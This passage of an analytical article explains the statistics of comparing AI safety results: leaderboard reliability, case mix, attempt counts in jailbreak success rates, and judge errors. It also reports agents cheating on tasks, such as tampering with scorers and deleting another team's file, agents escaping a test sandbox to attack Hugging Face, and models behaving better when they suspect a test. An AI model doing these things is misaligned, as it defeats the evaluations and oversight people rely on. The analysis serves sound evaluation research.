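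Abel and Lyratzopoulos then imagined much better conditions, in which a computer selected deaths for review so well that half were preventable. They also assumed that all 160 hospitals were equally good. With 13 reviews per hospital, reviewers would still find about 5.5 times as many preventable deaths at the hospital that looked worst as at the one that looked best, for example 11 and 2.

They recommend checking a ranking's reliability, also called its rankability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in performance:

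rankability = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance due to chance)

Suppose a leaderboard compares ten models with harm rates of around 4 percent, using 500 independent outputs from each. Chance gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, rankability is about 0.25, so three-quarters of the variation on the leaderboard is due to chance. Raising rankability to 0.8 would take about 6,100 outputs per model. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 2 points, 500 outputs per model would be enough.

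A leaderboard can have high rankability because of a few very bad models, even if it can't distinguish the best ones from each other. NOHARM, for example, clearly separated strong systems from weak ones, but the differences among its four leading tools for doctors were not statistically significant. Abel and Lyratzopoulos also point out that it is easier to distinguish a hospital from the national average than from another hospital. A model can therefore be significantly better than average without being significantly better than the model ranked below it.

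Giving both models the same prompts makes a comparison more precise. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 40 of 1,000 prompts and model B to 25, and 15 of those prompts get harmful answers from both. If the models had received different prompts, the difference of 15 harmful answers would have a margin of error of about 15.5, so it could be due to chance. With the same prompts, only the 35 that got a harmful answer from exactly one model affect the comparison. The margin of error falls to about 11.6, so the difference is statistically significant.

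### What has to match

A fair comparison needs more than the same prompts.

| What should match | What can happen if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Prompts | One model gets harder or riskier questions |
| Unit, including the number of attempts | A rate per conversation appears beside a rate per response |
| Rubric | One team counts missing advice as harm and the other doesn't |
| Raters, who shouldn't know which model they are rating | One team is stricter, or raters favor a model they trust |
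| Severity line | One team counts mild harms and the other only serious ones |

The simplest way to keep the raters, rubric and severity threshold the same is to shuffle both models' outputs together, remove the models' names and have the same people rate every output. Raters may still recognize a model from its style.

When two companies have published separate rates, an outsider can reanalyze one company's outputs by the other's rules, as the Australian and American investigators did with hospital data. This requires access to the outputs, or at least to detailed ratings of them.

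### Case mix

Hospitals that treat sicker patients are likely to have more deaths, so comparisons between hospitals have to account for case mix, the proportion of easy and hard cases. AI benchmarks also have a case mix, which their designers choose.

*HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tested whether models help people manipulate someone in a close relationship. In half of its 1,000 conversations, the user is a would-be manipulator, and in the other half, the user may be a victim and needs help. On average, the eight unprotected models gave harmful help in 78.9 percent of the manipulators' conversations and 41.4 percent of all conversations. The overall rate is about half as high because half of the users weren't asking for harmful help. If manipulators had made up a tenth of the conversations, the overall rate would have been around 10 percent with the same models.

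Case mix can also change how models rank. Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful help in 79.4 percent of the manipulators' conversations and DeepSeek-v4-pro in 78.8 percent, but over all conversations DeepSeek's rate was higher, at 44.0 percent compared with 39.8. The published figures imply that DeepSeek also gave harmful help in about 9 percent of the victims' conversations, while Qwen almost never did. Publishing a rate for each group shows such differences.

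In ordinary use, nobody controls the case mix, meaning the kinds of conversations each model handles. A safer model can therefore have a higher overall harm rate if more of its conversations are high-risk.

| | Everyday conversations | Health conversations | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10% of 90,000 | 2.0% of 10,000 | 0.29% |
| Model B | 0.05% of 50,000 | 1.0% of 50,000 | 0.53% |

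Model B is half as likely as model A to cause harm in each kind of conversation, but its overall rate is nearly twice as high because more of its users ask about health. To correct for this, a researcher can apply each model's rates to the same mix of conversations. With 70 percent everyday conversations and 30 percent about health, model A's rate would be 0.67 percent and model B's 0.34 percent.

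This corrects only for recorded differences. If model B's users also had more serious illnesses, the researcher would need to divide the health conversations by severity too.

A benchmark can also contain cases that don't belong there. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the companies' policies would prohibit. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answered all ten would be scored as unsafe even though most of its answers were acceptable.

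### One attempt or 392

Researchers often compare models by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attacker gets the model to comply. They also use it to compare attacks, known as jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates are comparable only if they are meant to measure comparable things and each measures its target accurately.

They found a comparison that failed the first condition. An attack called Generation Exploitation had a reported success rate of 89 percent on a Llama 2 model, while a rival called GCG had 31 percent. But the researchers who tested Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful. They collected only one response per request for GCG. If a request has a 1 percent chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 attempts is

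1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98 percent

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to testing a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

They also tested how much an attacker can achieve just by repeating a request. They sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with a setting that makes its answers more random, and got at least one harmful answer to 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best had succeeded on 88 percent. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different judges. But the earlier comparison had tried each plain request only once, which made the jailbreaks look far more impressive.

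Both units are valid. *The Great Pretender* (2026) cites researchers who argue that success over many attempts is a better measure of operational risk, which makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying. The rate per attempt is more relevant for a parent who asks once about a child's medicine.

The choice also changes how far apart two models appear. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of a security company's safety tests, describes a November 2026 contest in which people tried to break 24 models. They succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, and 11.4 percent on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant. The last two rows of this table are calculated on the assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success.

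| Attempts allowed | GPT-6.1 Terra | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 11.4% | 38 |
| 15 | 4.4% | 84% | 19 |
| 392 | 69% | Nearly 100% | 1.4 |

In practice, some requests work much more often than others, so the chance of success would probably rise more slowly with repeated attempts. Still, a model that looks 38 times as safe per attempt may look only slightly safer against someone who keeps trying.

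### When relative rates hold

Developers often accept that their absolute harm rates are unreliable but argue that the rates still show which model is safer. This can be true. The DisaBench annotators disagreed about how harmful the prompts were but ranked the categories of harm almost identically.

The argument works when a rater makes the same errors on both models. In that case,

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

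As long as the rater does better than chance, the safer model will have the lower observed rate on average, but the ratio between the two models' observed rates will usually be wrong. For the rater described earlier, with 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, the observed rate was 1.09 percent when the true harm rate was 0.1 percent. If model A's true rate is 0.1 percent and model B's is 0.2 percent, model B's observed rate will be 1.18 percent, which is only 8 percent higher than model A's even though its true rate is twice as high.

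A small difference in the rater's errors can reverse this order. If the rater's specificity is 99.1 percent on model B's outputs instead of 99 percent, model B's observed rate falls to 1.08 percent, slightly below model A's.

Even if a judge is equally accurate on both models, its errors can affect their measured harm rates differently. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce harmful output half of the time, and a judge classifies 80 percent of each model's outputs correctly. The measured harm rate is 46 percent for one model and 60 percent for the other, because most of the judge's errors on the first model are missed harms and most of its errors on the second are false alarms.

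Changing the judge has reversed the ranking of real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study of an attack on two Claude models. With a rule-based judge, the attack was counted as successful on 24 percent of requests to Claude Haiku and 40 percent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet. A developer could have made either model look safer by choosing which judge to use.

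A judge's error rate can differ between two models because the models write in different styles. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of the outputs could raise the share of harmful outputs a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two common judges on more than five million outputs from 25 models. The gap between the attack success rates measured with each judge varied substantially with the model and the attack.

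Attacks can also exploit a judge's errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people checked 6,642 outputs that an automated judge had flagged and considered only 1,437 of them harmful. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so it has many chances to trigger a false alarm. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. The other judges in the study were right only slightly more often than a coin flip, but they would probably do better on ordinary outputs, because the outputs they were tested on had all been flagged already.

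Experiments by Tan and colleagues show both sides of the argument. The researchers developed a filter that stops a conversation when it detects manipulation, and used several LLM judges to measure how much harm remained.

| Judge | Harmful without the filter | Harmful with the filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.4% | 7.1% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 34.8% | 1.3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9% | 0.9% | 89% |

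Without the filter, the harm rates reported by three judges differed more than fourfold, but all three showed that the filter removed most of the harm. A fourth judge, Llama-3.2-3B, reported more harm in several of the filtered versions than in the unfiltered ones. It seems to have misclassified refusals as harmful help, and because the filter works by adding refusals, these errors fell mostly on the filtered versions.

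Developers can check for this by measuring the judge's performance separately for each model, as Fiedler recommends. Chouldechova and colleagues would also report it for each type of attack. Agreement between several judges is weaker evidence that they are accurate, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which the judges nearly always agreed but were often wrong.

### Several measures of one update

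Comparing a developer's new model with its old one can be difficult even though the same company measures both, because companies change their tests as well as their models. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025 to handle distressed users better, it reported the improvement in three ways. The reductions in the last column of the table below are calculated from the published pass rates.

| Topic | Ordinary use, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests, compared with August's GPT-5 |
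|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 65% fewer bad responses | 39% fewer | 89% fewer (from 73% to 8%) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 61% fewer (from 23% to 9%) |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 94% fewer (from 50% to 3%) |

The reduction for psychosis and mania was 39, 65 or 89 percent, depending on the measure. These figures don't contradict each other, because the methods differed. The clinicians used a different baseline, GPT-4o, and judged whether responses were desirable, while the automated tests checked whether responses followed OpenAI's guidelines. Both used difficult conversations, whereas the estimates for ordinary use covered conversations with real users.

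OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports two tests for self-harm that check only whether a response contains prohibited content. Failures fell by a little under half in both, from 12.6 to 6.7 percent when users expressed an intention to harm themselves and from 19.5 to 11.0 percent when they asked for instructions.

The automated tests may exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a new model that was no better overall but had different weaknesses would score higher on them. To make the comparison fairer, OpenAI could add cases that the new model handles badly and run both models on the full set.

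The estimates for ordinary use avoid this problem, but they depend on a detector to find the relevant conversations. If OpenAI changed the detector between August and October, it would be comparing different kinds of conversation. It warns that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones, because its tools change over time.

A developer can keep its measurements comparable by saving a fixed set of old outputs and rating them again whenever the raters, rubric or judge changes. If the harm rate for these same outputs rises from 2 to 3 percent, the increase comes from the change in measurement. The developer can also run the old model on each new test, as OpenAI did with the August version of GPT-5.

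### Applying the checks to a current table

Gray Swan's tracker includes a table of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Twenty models attempted the same 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the system that scores the task, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using. The table below shows results for nine of the models as of early December 2026.

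| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The prompts are a strength of this comparison, because every model faced the same scenarios and Gray Swan keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. But this privacy also prevents outsiders from checking whether each scenario is a fair test of cheating, the way Chouldechova and colleagues checked the 160 published prompts.

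For each of the 25 scenarios, Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated, and then averages the 25 shares. An agent that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the others, would score 0.8 percent. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of scenarios, but that would be a fifth of one scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8 percent, so it must have cheated in at least 16 of the scenarios.

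Because of this averaging, a score of about 4 percent can mean that an agent cheats occasionally in many scenarios or every time in one. A company choosing an agent would want to know which, especially if that scenario resembled its own work. Gray Swan publishes results for each of the 11 environments in which the scenarios take place, which should help.

Chance can't explain the gap between the top and the bottom of the table, but it could explain some of the smaller gaps. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent, and if its interval is at least as wide, the difference between the two could be due to chance. Comparing the models scenario by scenario might show whether it is.

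Errors in deciding what counts as cheating also matter most for the models with the lowest cheating rates. If the judge wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest runs by Claude models, false alarms would account for most of their 4.1 percent cheating rate. The judge can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.8 percent of honest runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, but its error rate could be different for another company's models. Errors of a few percentage points would hardly affect the scores of Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash.

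The table doesn't account for severity, so tampering with a score counts the same as deleting another team's work. It also covers only one kind of hazard, so it doesn't show which model is safest overall. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting another hazard, instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

These rates are hard to compare with other measurements of cheating. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), from an independent evaluator, found cheating in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more, whereas Gray Swan's rates are percentages of all runs. If a quarter of METR's runs had succeeded and none of the failed ones had involved cheating, 16 percent of successful runs would be 4 percent of all runs. METR's tasks were also much harder than Gray Swan's ordinary ones.

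In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Its definition of cheating included searching the internet for solutions and attacking unrelated systems, according to CyberScoop. An agent can only do these things if the test gives it the opportunity, so the cheating rate depends partly on how much access the evaluators allow.

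### Models that notice they are being tested

Even a fair comparison on a test may not hold in ordinary use. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is plausible for a model that cheats often. It is less certain that a model that rarely cheats on the test will also behave well outside it, because some models can recognize when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

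Suppose model A cheats in 1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and 10 percent when it doesn't. Model B cheats in 5 percent of runs either way. Model A suspects a test in 80 percent of test runs, but in only 5 percent of runs in ordinary use.

| | Cheating rate in the test | Cheating rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8% | 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6% |
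| Model B | 5% | 5% |

Model A cheats less often than the other model in the test but almost twice as often in ordinary use. More test runs would only make the misleading test result more precise, and perfect raters wouldn't correct it, because model A did cheat less during the test.

A model can also behave worse because it knows it is being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Faisal writes that the agents were looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. An agent has no reason to deceive a scorer unless it thinks there is one, so a test could overstate how often some models would behave this way in ordinary work.

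Evaluators can check whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test by comparing runs in which its written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. This comparison is imperfect, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down, and the scenarios that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways too. A better check is to run more and less realistic versions of the same scenarios and see whether the cheating rate changes.

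Developers can test the ranking more directly by randomly sampling real tasks that each model has performed for users. The same raters would check all the sampled tasks for cheating without knowing which model did the work, and the developers would adjust for differences in the tasks. Outside evaluators usually can't do this because the companies hold the records.
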